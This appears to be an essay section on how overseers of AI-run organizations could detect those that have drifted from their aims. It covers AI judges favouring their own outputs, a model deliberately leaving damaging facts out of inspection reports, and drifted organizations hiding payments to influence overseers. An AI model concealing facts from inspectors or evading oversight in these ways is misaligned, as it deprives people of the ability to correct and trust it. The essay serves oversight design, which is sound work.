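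Not every AI judge favors its own answers or those of related models. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. In *UDA* (2025), some models scored their own answers up to 38% lower than other judges did, while others scored theirs up to 90% higher. An overseer would therefore have to measure the bias of the model it uses.

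These studies measured preferences between answers, which is different from an inspector's task. A model that slightly prefers its own prose might still report a missing safety record. None of the experiments tested the much greater risk that an organization has drifted from its intended aims and its model deliberately leaves out damaging facts.

Paying full price for the model would make its labor harder to withdraw, but it wouldn't remove this conflict. A better safeguard is to have models from unrelated families examine the same records, since they are less likely to share the bias. The overseer could also plant known faults in a sample of filings and count how many each model reports, a test similar to the Gujarat back-checks.

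### Sound organizations may pay, and drifted ones may hide

A sound AI system might fund oversight because it values being corrected, in which case voluntary payments could be reassuring. If 20% of sound organizations made such payments but only 10% of drifted ones did, finding one would lower the estimated chance that an organization had drifted from 5% to about 2.6%.

This objection is strongest when the payments are public. A system that wants strict oversight has little reason to hide its support, and it could give the money to a common fund without choosing which overseer receives it. Secrecy makes an innocent explanation less likely but still possible, since a company may keep a contract confidential to protect an unannounced product.

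The opposite objection is that a drifted organization may know what investigators look for, and could pay the levy on time, disclose everything and give nothing extra. In the original example, 30 of the 50 drifted organizations have no secret payments for investigators to find. An organization that passes the check therefore still has a 3% chance of having drifted, not much below the 5% chance before the check.

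Concealment also makes the payments that investigators find less informative. Suppose they find half of the secret payments made by sound organizations but only a tenth of those made by drifted ones, which hide them better. The chance that an organization they catch has drifted then falls from 51% to 17%. Publishing a list of suspicious signs could make this worse by showing organizations what to avoid.

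However, an organization that has drifted from its purpose and avoids every payment that would reveal this has also given up using money to influence its overseer. Strict payment rules can therefore protect the overseer even when they fail to reveal the drift. The organization could still try to influence the overseer through lobbying or through data that only it can supply.

### What people would need to see and control

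To tell sound organizations from those that have drifted, investigators would need a record of every payment or service to an overseer, showing which system proposed it, what instructions that system had, who approved it and who controls the payer. The record should include donated AI labor at market price and name the model that did the work. The organization's own AI system shouldn't be able to edit the record, because otherwise investigators would be relying on the system they were investigating.

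People would also need to control payments to overseers. The agent that buys supplies could be barred from making these payments, so that they required a separate account and a human decision. Owners would need to be able to freeze that account within minutes, which the companies in Deloitte's survey would find difficult.

A human signature doesn't prove that a human made the decision. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue," in which people who are asked to approve one request after another stop paying attention. They recommend rotating reviewers and slowing down some decisions. An organization could test its reviewers by occasionally sending them a payment they ought to refuse. If they approved it, their signatures on real payments would be poor evidence of human direction.

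The overseer also has to be able to work without the payer's support. It could keep enough staff and independent AI tools to finish an inspection even if it lost every donated AI agent that day. A compulsory levy on AI-run organizations could pay for the staff and tools, provided that people, rather than those organizations, decided how much it raised and who received the money.
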